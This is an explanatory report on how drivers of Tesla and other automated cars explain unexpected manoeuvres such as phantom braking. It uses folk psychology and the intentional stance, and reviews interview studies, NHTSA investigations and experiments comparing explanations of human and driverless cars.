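# How drivers explain automated cars: folk psychology, theory-theory and the intentional stance

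## What is folk psychology, and what do automated cars give drivers to explain?

In an automated car, software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Owners mostly still sit behind the wheel and watch the road, and sometimes the car does something they did not expect. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed sixteen American owners about these moments. One, a man in Washington State with a Tesla Model Y, recalled that when his car reached the crest of a hill, it would try to halt there, "because it couldn't see that there was road over there".

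He explained the car much as he might have explained a nervous learner. He thought it had failed to notice something about the road, and a driver who thinks the road has ended will stop. The explanation also let him predict that the car would probably have the same trouble at other crests, but not on a flat road. Perry and Ammari add that he took it as a reason to keep watching the car.

### Explaining by beliefs and desires

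Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions, feelings and traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) uses the term for the ordinary way of making sense of intentional actions in mental terms. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, use it more broadly for every idea people have about minds, including the rule of thumb that tired people are irritable and the common belief that robots have no minds. The broader sense is more useful for cars, because drivers talk about a car's temperament as well as its beliefs. Tesla encourages this by giving its driving profiles names such as "Chill" and "Assertive".

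Belief-desire explanation is central to folk psychology. It accounts for an action by something the agent wanted and something the agent took to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who knows this can explain why Steve has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and arrange to meet him there. The Tesla owner's remark is the same kind of explanation, but he took the desire to stay on the road for granted and mentioned only a missing perceptual belief. A perceptual belief is one that an agent forms about its surroundings from what it senses.

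Theory of mind is narrower than folk psychology. Thellman and Ziemke use the term for the ability to trace a particular individual's behaviour, including one's own, to underlying mental states. Many philosophers call using this ability mind-reading. On the standard view, it requires at least ascribing an attitude such as belief or desire, ascribing a content to it, and grasping how attitudes relate to one another. The owner's explanation of what the car did at the crest of the hill includes all three. The owner ascribed an attitude (seeing, or failing to see) and a content (that there is road on the far side), and relied on a connection between not seeing any road and not driving on.

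How people manage this is a matter of long dispute, and three accounts of it matter here.

Theory-theory is the view that people read minds by applying a largely tacit theory of how mental states cause behaviour. On this view, the Tesla owner inferred a hidden state from the car's stopping, roughly as a physicist infers a particle from its track.

Simulation theory is the view that people read minds by imagining themselves in the other's situation and seeing what they would decide. On this view, the owner pictured the crest from the cameras' position, found that he would brake too, and attributed that decision to the car.

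The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, gave the example of a chess computer. A human opponent can best predict its next move by asking which move would be most rational, without having to settle whether the computer really believes anything.

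Theory-theory and simulation theory are claims about what goes on in the person explaining. Dennett's proposal is about a strategy and when it works, so it could in principle be compatible with either of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as a "light duty" version of theory-theory, one that uses the vocabulary of belief and desire without a firm commitment to inner states that correspond to it.

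### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A remark such as "it couldn't see" invites several questions at once. Thellman and Ziemke separate four, here with the names they gave them:

- the reality question: do machines have minds?
- the belief question: do people think that machines have minds?
- the attribution question: which mental states do people ascribe to machines?
- the intentional stance question: does ascribing those states help people to predict what the machine will do?

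The Tesla owner's words are direct evidence only on the attribution question. They don't show whether he thinks his car has a mind. People who watch Donald Duck chase two chipmunks explain the chase by his anger, though they know that a drawing is not angry. Thellman and Ziemke similarly argue that the reality question makes no practical difference, because a discovery about the inner life of robots would not give people new ways to predict them. They support this conceptual argument by pointing to the absence of contrary evidence, and an experiment could still overturn it.

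The intentional stance question depends on how often predictions come true. People can predict a thermostat from its simple workings without ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but Dennett thought that the best chess computers of his day were practically unpredictable any other way. An automated car could fall anywhere between the two. Thellman and Ziemke found in 2019 that researchers had repeatedly shown that people ascribe mental states to robots, but had hardly measured whether doing so helps them. They also found studies that conflated different questions, for instance by treating a participant's belief that an opponent had no mind as proof that the participant had not used the intentional stance. Each of the four questions needs its own evidence, so this report keeps them separate.

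### Who drives, and what the driver cannot find out

The explanation a driver needs depends on who is in charge of the car. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. According to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, a Level 0 car gives warnings or intervenes briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 car gives continuous help with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 car helps with both. At these three levels, the driver is fully responsible for driving and has to monitor the road throughout. At Level 3, the system handles the whole driving task but a person has to stay available to take over, which Levels 4 and 5 do not require.

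Strictly speaking, then, drivers supervise only at Levels 1 and 2, with Level 3 as a borderline case in which the driver waits for a request. Perry and Ammari interviewed sixteen owners of cars they classify as Level 2 or 3, twelve of whom drove Teslas. Tesla calls its most capable system for private owners Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) cautions that the system requires active driver supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous. A supervising driver who feels the car brake has to explain the braking and decide whether to intervene at nearly the same moment.

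Such a driver has little information on which to base an explanation. In 2016, Burrell divided the opacity of machine learning in general into three kinds. Perry and Ammari adopt this division and find all three kinds in cars.

One is company secrecy. Manufacturers protect their algorithms and give owners little access even to the records of their own trips. Perry and Ammari asked all sixteen interviewees for their vehicle's data logs, but only one shared Tesla logs, a Californian whose state gives residents a legal right to request their data. Owners can choose an "Assertive" profile, but they have to learn by trial and error what it makes the car do.

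Drivers may also lack the expertise to explain the system correctly. An owner with a doctorate, who drove a Polestar through empty stretches of Montana and North Dakota, reasoned that the system used machine learning and so needed a steady supply of things to sense: "if it doesn't have enough input, it just can't keep going". This confuses training a network with using it. A network needs a great many examples during training, but engineers normally train it before the software reaches the car, so an empty road does not deprive it of the examples it needs.

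The remaining kind is the inscrutability of the network itself. Even if a manufacturer published everything and taught every owner to read it, owners would find millions or billions of numbers and no explanation of why the car stopped. This inscrutability comes from how engineers get a car to drive.

### How a car learns to drive

In the older, modular method, engineers divide driving into stages and build separate software for each. A perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction module estimates where each object will be in the next few seconds. A planning module then chooses a path. In the classic design, people wrote the planner's rules by hand, specifying what distance to keep, when to yield, and that the car must always be able to stop within the stretch of road known to be clear. A control module converts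 the path into steering and braking. The perception module may well contain neural networks, but the planner consists of rules that other people can read.

Suppose a modular car stops at the crest of a hill. An engineer who opened the log might find that the perception module had reported no drivable surface beyond twenty metres, and that the planner had applied its rule about clear road. "It couldn't see that there was road over there" would then be a fair paraphrase of the log.

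In an end-to-end system a single neural network, or several networks trained as one, leads from the sensors to the driving action. A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, known as weights, and nobody sets the weights by hand. The simplest way to find good ones is imitation, which engineers also call behavioural cloning. They collect recordings of people driving. Each recorded moment *i* pairs what the sensors registered, *s*ᵢ, with what the human driver did, *a*ᵢ, for instance a steering angle and a pressure on the brake. Given the same sensor readings, the network produces an action of its own, *f*(*s*ᵢ; θ), where θ stands for all the weights together. Training looks for the weights that make the average error over all *N* moments as small as possible:

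L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖ f(sᵢ; θ) − aᵢ ‖²

The expression between the double bars is the difference between the network's action and the human's. Squaring it makes every error positive and gives large errors more weight than small ones.

No one can solve for the best weights directly, so engineers use gradient descent, which improves them in small steps. One step is

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient, ∇L, shows how much the average error would rise if each weight went up slightly on its own. Each training step moves every weight in the opposite direction, and the learning rate, η, is a small number that sets how far. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of recordings, and training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

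A toy case with a single weight shows the arithmetic. The sensor reading is the darkness of the road ahead, from 0 to 1, and the network brakes with a force equal to the weight times the darkness. The weight is 0.5 and the car approaches the shadow of a bridge, with darkness 0.8, so the network brakes at 0.4. The human driver in the recording did not brake at all, so the squared error is 0.16. The gradient is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.436. At the next such shadow the network brakes at about 0.35. After many more steps on similar recordings it will hardly brake for shadows, although the procedure only corrects errors and includes no definition of a shadow and no reason, such as harmlessness, not to brake for one.

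The formula is an average, so rare situations count for very little. If ten moments in a million show the crest of a steep hill, and the network gets every one of them wrong by a full unit, they raise the average by only 0.00001. The formula also covers only recorded moments, so it does not constrain what the network does in other situations. Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation*, observe that current methods for learning to drive concentrate on behavioural cloning and that the results often generalise poorly to new situations.

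One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in a simulator and training adjusts its weights towards higher scores for the outcome, instead of towards a human example. The behaviour of a network trained in both ways reflects both the human driving it copied and the outcomes its engineers chose to reward.

### What is learned and what is hand-designed in the cars of 2025 and 2026

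Tesla and Waymo, the Google sister company that runs robotaxis, both describe their driving systems as mostly learned. In this report, a learned driver is any driving system whose behaviour comes mainly from a neural network trained on data rather than from hand-written rules. The two companies differ in how much structure their engineers have kept around the network.

Waymo gives the more detailed account in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component of its system fuses readings from cameras, lidar (which measures distance by laser) and radar. A second, slower component, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. During training, the error signal can pass through the whole chain, so in this respect the system is end to end.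 The full-sized networks are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller "student" networks to do what the large ones can do. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human driving. It now has far more miles from its own driverless cars, and it turns flawed episodes into training examples by generating a better course of action for each.

People still design several parts of the system. Waymo's engineers require the network to produce an explicit description of the scene, with objects, their attributes and a graph of the road, alongside its learned internal codes. They supply detailed maps, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens to a memory that the system uses as one more input. They also added a separate onboard validation layer, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that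 fail. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so it is not entirely hand-written. A passenger who feels the car brake cannot tell whether the braking came from the driving network or from the validation layer rejecting the network's proposed path.

Waymo argues that these additions make its system safer than its rivals'. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". He has a commercial interest in saying so. The technical worry behind his claim is that no one can easily find out how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions, and Perry and Ammari describe the same inscrutability from the driver's point of view.

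Tesla has gone further towards a single network. Its report on the second quarter of 2025 described a "camera-only architecture" with neural networks trained on data from its fleet of millions of vehicles (Tesla, 2025). In a post that October, covered by the trade site Teslarati, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, explained that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". In the formula above, an error in braking changes the weights that process the camera image as well as those nearest the brake. The network can still have internal structure. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, describes cameras whose input is used to build a model of the area around the car, and a computer that runs neural networks to "make decisions", wording also used by drivers who say that the car decided something.

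People at Tesla still chose the sensors and which driving profiles to offer, and they set the conditions under which the driver must pay attention. Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2025) lists the control software for the vehicle's performance and safety systems separately from the self-driving networks, and the company writes most of that software itself. But Tesla largely dropped hand-written planning when it moved to the end-to-end design in version 12 of Full Self-Driving.

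This change makes the evidence from drivers harder to interpret. Ten of Perry and Ammari's twelve Tesla owners, including the man whose car stopped at the crest of the hill, had the system when it was still called "FSD Beta". Some of what they remember may therefore come from versions whose planning rules engineers had written by hand.

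## What do drivers say when the car does something they did not expect?

Drivers explain a surprising manoeuvre in several ways, and the same driver often uses more than one. Some explanations refer to what the car saw or thought. Others attribute no mental state to the car and refer to slush on a sensor, a mistake in a map or a choice by the engineers. When the car brakes on an empty road, many drivers have no explanation.

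The evidence comes mainly from two sets of interviews. Perry and Ammari spoke to each of their sixteen owners for 45 to 90 minutes. They recruited owners through social media, a research-volunteer platform and flyers at charging stations, and accepted only people who had owned their car for at least six months. Thirteen of the sixteen were men. Researchers led from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands interviewed 103 Tesla users over Zoom between February and June 2022. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Most had FSD Beta as well as Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for highways. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) used the same interviews in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* to study when and why drivers switch the system off, and when it switches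 itself off. The Delft researchers did not ask for explanations of the car's behaviour, but drivers offered many.

Both groups were volunteers, and the Delft researchers found theirs in online communities of Tesla owners, so these people may talk more technically than other drivers. Tesla also chose who could test FSD Beta, favouring presidents of owners' clubs and people with high safety scores. The software is also old by now. The Delft drivers used versions from early 2022, before Tesla's end-to-end design, and Perry and Ammari do not say when they held their interviews.

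Interviewees were also relying on memory, and a driver may have worked out an explanation long after the event or picked one up from a forum. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, partly avoided this problem by having sixteen drivers think aloud on a highway near Gothenburg, in a car that a hidden person drove for part of the way. They concluded that drivers' preconceptions were a major source of their mistakes about the system, so a driver may explain an incident with an idea they already held. None of these researchers asked the same people to explain a human driver's mistakes, a comparison that needs a controlled experiment.

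### What the car can see

Drivers often say that the car could or couldn't see something. Sometimes they are talking about what the car believed, and sometimes only about whether its view was blocked, so counting every "see" as mind-reading would overestimate how often drivers do it. The man whose Tesla stopped at the crest of a hill meant that the car lacked a perceptual belief. It couldn't see *that* there was road on the other side. But when he said that the system would hand control back on sharp country bends "if it couldn't see around the corner", he was talking about line of sight, and the same would be true of a camera on a tripod. A Delft interviewee said much the same about heavy rain, when water gets on the cameras and "it can't see any longer".

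Some drivers say what they think the car perceives. One Delft interviewee had driven across the United States and found that some states paint no dotted line where an exit lane begins. At such places, the interviewee said, "the car thinks the lane is very wide". Because it is "always trying to center itself", it drifts towards the middle of the two lanes combined, then swerves at the last second when they separate. This is a complete belief-desire explanation, in which the odd behaviour follows from an aim and a false perceptual belief. A driver can also use it to predict where the car will do the same thing again, and this one turned the system off.

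Other remarks about perception are more like lists of what the car reacts to. A Tesla owner in Tennessee told Perry and Ammari that his car had "spotted" a deer and swerved around it, but that it would drive straight through large boxes and potholes. A Maryland owner said that his would not "avoid anything that does not look like a cone". A Virginian thought the car could detect pedestrians whom a driver pulling out of a driveway could not see. These remarks help predict what the car will do, but they don't explain why it reacts to a deer and not to a box.

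### How the car decides

One Tesla owner in New Jersey said that at junctions where more than two roads meet, his car "would be trying to figure out which way to go". Sometimes "it would look like it was committing to the wrong road", and he usually took over. His "look like" is a small hedge, since he was describing how the car's movements looked to him.

He gave a different explanation for the car's behavior on unprotected left turns, where the driver has to cross oncoming traffic that has the right of way. He called the car "hesitant" there too, but put this down to "whatever algorithms they put in" to make it extra cautious. He thought it would drive more smoothly if "they" relaxed some of the precautions. Here he explained the hesitation by the engineers' worry about accidents, rather than by the car's own reasons.

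Delft interviewees went further and spoke the car's thoughts aloud. One said a Tesla creeping into a left turn was "still kind of thinking" and gave its thought as "Should I go?" Another voiced a sudden lane change as "Oh, I need to change lanes." A third described a car that has stopped for someone, who pauses to thank the driver. The interviewee had the car decide that "if you're not gonna go, I'm just going to go instead", which credits it with a conclusion about another person's intentions.

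These speeches are weak evidence that drivers hold a theory about the car, because the same interviewees voice their own thoughts and their passengers' thoughts in the same way, and many people tell stories like this. The interviews were not designed to show whether any of the interviewees meant the speeches literally.

### What the car is like

Drivers also explain the car's behaviour by its character, often in terms from Tesla's driving profiles. Perry and Ammari list an "Average" profile between "Chill" and "Assertive", and also call "Assertive" "Mad Max". The New Jersey owner thought that an "Aggressive" setting drove "more like a human", because people roll through stop signs all the time. A Californian with a doctorate found "Chill" "way too conservative", because her Tesla stopped completely at speed bumps where she expected it only to slow down.

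Timidity helps predict what a human driver will do because a timid driver is timid on most days and most roads. A car's timidity can be a menu setting, and the Tennessee owner talked about it that way: "I changed the lane change to *Mad Max*." A driver who blames "Chill" for a needless stop is using a word for temperament, but is also naming a cause that a few taps on the screen would remove. The names can also mislead. The Virginian picked "Chill" expecting it to be more comfortable for his wife, but found that the steady speed it kept on curving ramps caused seasickness.

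Nordhoff and colleagues report that the Delft drivers made their own comparisons, likening FSD Beta to a "drunk toddler" and a "teenage student driver". One described it as a five-year-old learning to drive. These comparisons convey that the car is unpredictable in general and that somebody has to watch it, but they don't explain any particular manoeuvre.

Drivers attribute feelings to the car mostly when they describe the alarms that sound when a driver stops paying attention. The car "will get mad at you, and beep", one person told the Delft researchers. Another said that it "starts panicking", but mostly retracted this in the next sentence, saying that "All it really does is basically slow down" and then brake to a stop.

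### Explanations with no mind in them

A mechanistic explanation gives the prior events or conditions that produced the behaviour. Drivers offer many of these, especially about weather and road markings. A Texan with a Mitsubishi noticed that his system switched off when it lost track of the middle of the road: "It's using the line so it'll lose its thing." The Californian thought that the yellow centre lines became "a little wonky" for the car on very hot days. The man from Tennessee blamed one failure on "the density of the rain". A woman in Washington State said her Tesla handed back control only when it "doesn't have the appropriate input".

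Another Californian got into serious trouble at a construction site, where the painted line ran up against a concrete barrier and in places went under it. He grabbed the wheel, and he told Perry and Ammari that any driver who sees lines disappearing under a barrier should do the same. To get out of trouble, he needed to understand only that the car follows the line and that the line led into concrete, and it would not have helped him to add that the car believed the lane continued.

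The Delft interviews contain similar cases. One driver's Autopilot stopped working in winter because slush was covering the radar. Another knew a freeway corner where "the map data is wrong", and switched the system off before it and on again afterwards. A third saw the car lurch out of a turning lane and suspected "some sort of curve optimization for smoothness". This last explanation cites a purpose, but it is the designers' purpose rather than the car's.

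People mix these styles freely. One interviewee, whose route to work has a bus lane, complained that the car "wants to go into that right lane" every time, and said Tesla's engineers "just need to program it" to read the words on the road. The two remarks may have been minutes apart, because Nordhoff and De Winter sometimes joined sentences from different parts of an interview into one quotation, but the same person made both and evidently saw no conflict between them.

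Mechanistic reasoning was also common in a small study of newer users. Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, lent a Tesla Model S to ten commuters in Iowa for a working week each. They then asked nine of them what the car would do in various situations and, when an answer needed explaining, why they thought so. Eight said drivers should not use the system on icy roads, mainly because it would not be able to detect the lane markings. One person wrongly thought the car could probably detect ice and turn off its own steering.

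Explaining the car as a machine did not always lead participants to predict its behavior correctly. Only two of the nine knew the car would not react to roundabouts, intersections or red lights. One participant correctly reasoned that it would ignore intersections because they have no markings to follow, but expected it to stop at red lights. Four thought it could handle all three.

The method may have encouraged this kind of answer. "What does the car do if" is a question about capabilities, and the participants had never met most of the situations but had been through two training sessions. Salehi and colleagues quote only one remark, from a driver who thought such technologies exist to correct human drivers. The reasons about lane markings are in the researchers' words, so we can't tell whether the drivers said the car "couldn't see" them.

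### Whose words are they?

The same problem affects Perry and Ammari's main claim about language. In their abstract, they write that drivers often use anthropomorphic metaphors, and they give three examples in quotation marks: systems that "see", "hesitate" or become "overwhelmed". Drivers did talk about seeing, and the New Jersey owner did call his car hesitant, but "overwhelmed" appears in none of the drivers' remarks that Perry and Ammari print.

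Another New Jersey owner said that on busy city streets, where there are too many vehicles and pedestrians and "too many variables", the car "senses everything and it will stop", and then it will not move. Perry and Ammari take him to mean that the car, like a person, has a limited capacity for attention, and that the crowd exceeds it. The words "too many" give this reading some support, but he may have meant that the car notices everybody and yields to everybody. On the first reading, the car may miss a pedestrian; on the second, it will notice every pedestrian but never get across the junction.

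Perry and Ammari also use "confusion" in ways the drivers did not. A Californian described a movement when he said that his car "would get jerky on traffic circles". Perry and Ammari add that this suggests the system was confused or undecided. The woman who disliked "Chill" said that the car drops out of Autopilot "whenever things get slightly confusing". She was calling the situation confusing, but Perry and Ammari later write of the system giving up control at moments of "confusion". They also call the Tennessee owner's remarks about the deer a theory based on size, although he said that the boxes and potholes were large too.

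Drivers do sometimes use anthropomorphic words. One of the Delft interviewees said of a Tesla that had entered the oncoming lane, "It got confused." But the Delft researchers add some anthropomorphism as well. In their model, Nordhoff and De Winter treat car and driver as "equivalent agents" that assess each other. The car may "perceive" that the driver is not vigilant, although it only has a reading from a sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. Oddly, the researchers reserve the phrase "theory of mind" for drivers' guesses about how passengers and other road users feel, and do not apply it to what drivers say about the car.

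Perry and Ammari write that they regard themes as something researchers construct rather than find in the data. That is a respectable way to do qualitative research, but it means that their themes cannot measure how often drivers use mental language. They do not count mental and mechanistic explanations, and a count based on the printed quotations would reflect what they chose to print.

### Phantom braking

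Phantom braking is when an automated car brakes suddenly for no reason the driver can see. The man who had readily explained why his Tesla stopped at the crest of a hill told Perry and Ammari that he didn't "really understand what triggers" phantom braking. He suggested that the front camera might be "getting an optical illusion" that the car was heading down into a hole, but admitted that they hadn't figured out "the latest bout".

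His guess has the same form as his explanation of the hill, because a car that believed the road was falling away would have good reason to brake. But he could see the hill, and he could see the next one too. When he looked around after phantom braking, he found nothing the car could have mistaken for a hole. The guess explained why the car might have braked, but he couldn't use it to predict when the phantom braking would happen again.

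The Californian who disliked "Chill" had a better possible explanation for why her car braked suddenly at 75 miles an hour with traffic behind it. She suspected the shadows of overpasses, which she could test on the next sunny day. Records from the American regulator, NHTSA, offer some support. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) opened an investigation after 354 complaints in nine months that Teslas braked at highway speed "without warning, at random". NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed it in June 2026. By then, the agency had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla 25,731, or about 25,900 once duplicates were removed, among 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars of model years 2021 and 2022. In a typical report, the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds and the driver saw no vehicle ahead. Many of the complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on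 the road.

This fits her guess but doesn't confirm it, because sun and shadow are common on highways and NHTSA does not report how often the cars passed through shadows without braking. The agency identified no collisions and closed the case without naming a cause. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

Some of the Delft drivers blamed phantom braking on a change of hardware. One recalled that it became frequent "when they went to the vision only". Tesla had stopped combining radar with cameras in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some of the company's complaint and field data matched that change. This is probably the best explanation that any driver offered, but it could account for an increase in phantom braking across the fleet after 2021 without explaining why one car braked at a particular place and time.

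Many drivers stop looking for a reason. One driver's Tesla kept "slamming on the brakes" in the desert, with ten miles of visible road and no other cars. Another complained that "my car just decides to randomly brake hard". "Decides" is a mental verb, but the driver mentions no belief or desire, and "randomly" rules them out, so saying that the car decided adds nothing here to saying that it braked.

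Drivers who say the car had "no reason" to act may also just not have found the reason yet. A Delft interviewee was crossing an intersection on a green light when Autopilot braked "out of nowhere". The driver was baffled until another car crossed in front at high speed. If that car had turned off a moment earlier, the driver would have described the event as phantom braking.

Complaints to NHTSA are a rough guide to how common the problem is, because they partly reflect publicity. They rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and the press coverage. In early 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the braking, and reports have since dropped to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. These figures cover only the two model years under investigation.

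Drivers also use the name "phantom braking" for the actions of different systems. NHTSA's investigation left out automatic emergency braking, which stays on in the background whether or not the driver has engaged any assistance, and which sounds a warning when it acts. The dispute in France is about this system. Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*, reports that eleven drivers there have filed a legal complaint, while the transport ministry investigates possible software or sensor faults. A driver who feels the brakes come on may not know which of the car's systems applied them.

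Asking the seller or the manufacturer does not always help. A Colorado owner complained to NHTSA about phantom braking in a Tesla with 50 miles on it. The dealer told the owner that the car was "in learning mode" and needed a software update (VehicleFlaws, *NHTSA Complaint #11456758*). In France, a member of the Assemblée nationale objected in a parliamentary question that manufacturers usually make the relevant data accessible only through their own tools. Without the maker's consent or a lawsuit, a driver there cannot prove that the car malfunctioned.

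## Do people explain a self-driving car as they explain a human driver?

The interviews can't show whether an owner who says that a Tesla "couldn't see" the road would say the same of a taxi driver. An experimenter can test this by showing two groups of people the same manoeuvre, leading one group to think that a person is driving and the other that software is, and comparing their explanations. In the few experiments of this kind, the two groups gave similar answers on average, but people agreed less with one another about a driverless car. Only part of the largest experiment compared human and automated driving.

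### The same scene with and without a driver

Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, showed 49 people in Sweden pictures of a car in eight situations, each with a one-line description. Twenty-six of them saw a man at the wheel. The other 23 saw nearly identical pictures with nobody in the driver's seat. Four situations involved giving way to a pedestrian or cyclist at a crossing, two involved another car in a car park, and two involved charging the car. Half of the behaviours were desirable and half undesirable.

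Participants rated how intentional the car's behaviour was on a seven-point scale. They then rated how plausible each of seven causes was: a conscious goal, an action, the outcome of an action, an uncontrollable event, a temporary state, a disposition, or some feature of a person or thing nearby. The causes come from a psychological model of how people explain human behaviour, so the experiment tests whether the model also fits explanations of a car's behaviour.

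Average ratings of intentionality were 4.32 with a driver and 4.42 without, a difference well within chance. Participants rated undesirable behaviour as more intentional without a driver (3.71 against 2.97), a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.37). In the ratings of causes, three of the 56 comparisons (seven causes in eight situations) differed, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual five per cent threshold. Two of these differences are small enough to be flukes. The third, on whether a conscious goal explained an undesirable state of the car, was large (*d* = 1.18) and is harder to dismiss.

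The other 53 comparisons do not prove that people judged the two alike, because with groups this small, a single comparison has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The result for undesirable behaviour is also less reliable than it looks, because the analysis treated each rating as a separate observation although every participant gave several.

Two features of the design may have made the groups' responses more similar. Only 17 of the 23 people in the driverless group said afterwards that they had noticed the car was driverless, so some of the others may have thought they were rating a human driver. Both groups also answered questions about "the car's behavior", even when a man was at the wheel.

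The groups differed more clearly in how much their members agreed with each other. Petrovych and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly on every situation and around 0 when ratings of the same situation vary as much as ratings of different situations. The correlation for intentionality was .96 with a driver and .80 without one. It was also lower without a driver for six of the seven causes, dropping from .66 to .23 for dispositions and from .64 to −.10 for features of the surroundings.

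These figures, even the .80, are high partly because they describe the average of a whole group, and averaging smooths out individual differences. For a single rater, the equivalent figures are roughly 0.5 with a driver and 0.15 without. So two people looking at the same driverless car could easily disagree about whether it meant to do what it did, even though their group's average was close to the average for a human driver. The margins of error are wide and overlap slightly, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

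The method came from an earlier experiment on a humanoid robot, reported in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017). Ninety students judged the behavior of "Ellis", presented to 47 of them as a woman and to the other 43 as a robot. Ellis's actions included mopping the kitchen floor, burning a cake and lying about having cooked the dinner. Average ratings of intentionality were again almost the same, 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. The causes students gave for the behavior differed between the woman and the robot in twelve comparisons, nine of which concerned goals or dispositions.

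Participants found dispositions more plausible as causes of the woman's behaviour than of the robot's in five of the eight cases. The Swedish word for "disposition" in the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait", and people may have hesitated to give a robot a personality. By contrast, Tesla owners talk about "Chill" and "Assertive" cars, although those words come from Tesla's menu.

However, people thought a conscious goal was a more likely cause of three of the four undesirable behaviours when the robot was responsible than when a person was. When Ellis broke a glass, for example, the average rating for a goal was 2.5 for the robot and 1.6 for the woman. Both experiments suggest that people see more intention in a machine's mishaps than in a person's. Perhaps people expect humans to make mistakes but assume that a machine does what someone set it to do, though neither experiment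 tested this.

Students agreed about the robot's intentions almost as much as about the woman's (0.97 compared with 0.99). For a single rater, the robot's figure is equivalent to about 0.4, still well above the driverless car's. People may find a humanoid robot easier to interpret than a car, but mopping and breaking a glass may also just be easier to tell apart than different traffic situations.

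### Three ways to explain a stop

In both Swedish experiments, the researchers supplied the explanations and participants only rated them. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked people to write their own explanations and sorted them into types. The types are easiest to see in the example of a car that stops at a crossing.

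A teleological explanation cites a purpose, goal or function, as in "the car stopped to let the pedestrians cross". A mechanistic explanation cites prior events, as in "the car stopped because pedestrians had stepped into the road". A counterfactual explanation describes how things could have gone differently, as in "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped".

Whether an explanation is teleological or mechanistic doesn't depend on whether it refers to mental states. An explanation that cites a function counts as teleological even if nobody has that function in mind at the time, as when someone says that traffic laws exist to prevent accidents. Gyevnar and colleagues class the remark that a car "saw the crossing" as mechanistic, because the seeing came before the slowing down. By that rule, the Tesla owner who said that his car couldn't see the road beyond a hill gave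 a mechanistic explanation, although he was talking about what the car believed. So people who prefer teleological explanations of cars don't necessarily prefer explanations that refer to the car's mental states.

Counterfactuals can also state the purpose of an action. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" changes the action instead of its cause, and gives the reason for stopping. Participants in the experiment were asked for the other kind, which changes the circumstances.

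### What people wrote and how others rated it

The 54 participants were Americans, and each watched seven of 14 short animated scenes from above. In one, a ball rolls into the road from behind a truck, and a blue car brakes sharply as a child follows the ball. In another, the blue car slows for a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. After each scene, participants described what the blue car had done, explained why, explained how the scene had influenced it, and suggested changes that would have made it act differently. Half of them read throughout that the blue car was a "self-driving car", while the other half read only that it was a "car".

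Gyevnar and colleagues then recruited 382 other people, 26 of whom failed attention checks, to rate the explanations. Each rater saw one scene and judged 13 explanations of it on five-point scales. They averaged the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into a single measure of quality.

The type of prompt had a small effect. Compared with the counterfactual prompt, the mechanistic prompt raised quality by 0.10 and the teleological prompt by 0.09, so asking for a purpose produced no better explanations than asking for influences. When raters judged whether each explanation helped them decide when to trust the car, the advantage shrank to 0.04 for both prompts, and the margin of error for the teleological prompt included zero.

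The purpose raters perceived in an explanation mattered more than the prompt it was written for. Raters scored how far each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this perceived purpose was the best predictor of quality. The researchers checked this by removing one predictor at a time from their statistical model and comparing the fit using the Akaike information criterion, on which lower is better. The model scored 14,262 without perceived purpose, 14,139 without mentions of the road layout and traffic laws, and 14,108 without mentions of other road users. Perceived purpose was also the best predictor of trust, and it was associated with higher quality even in explanations written for the other prompts.

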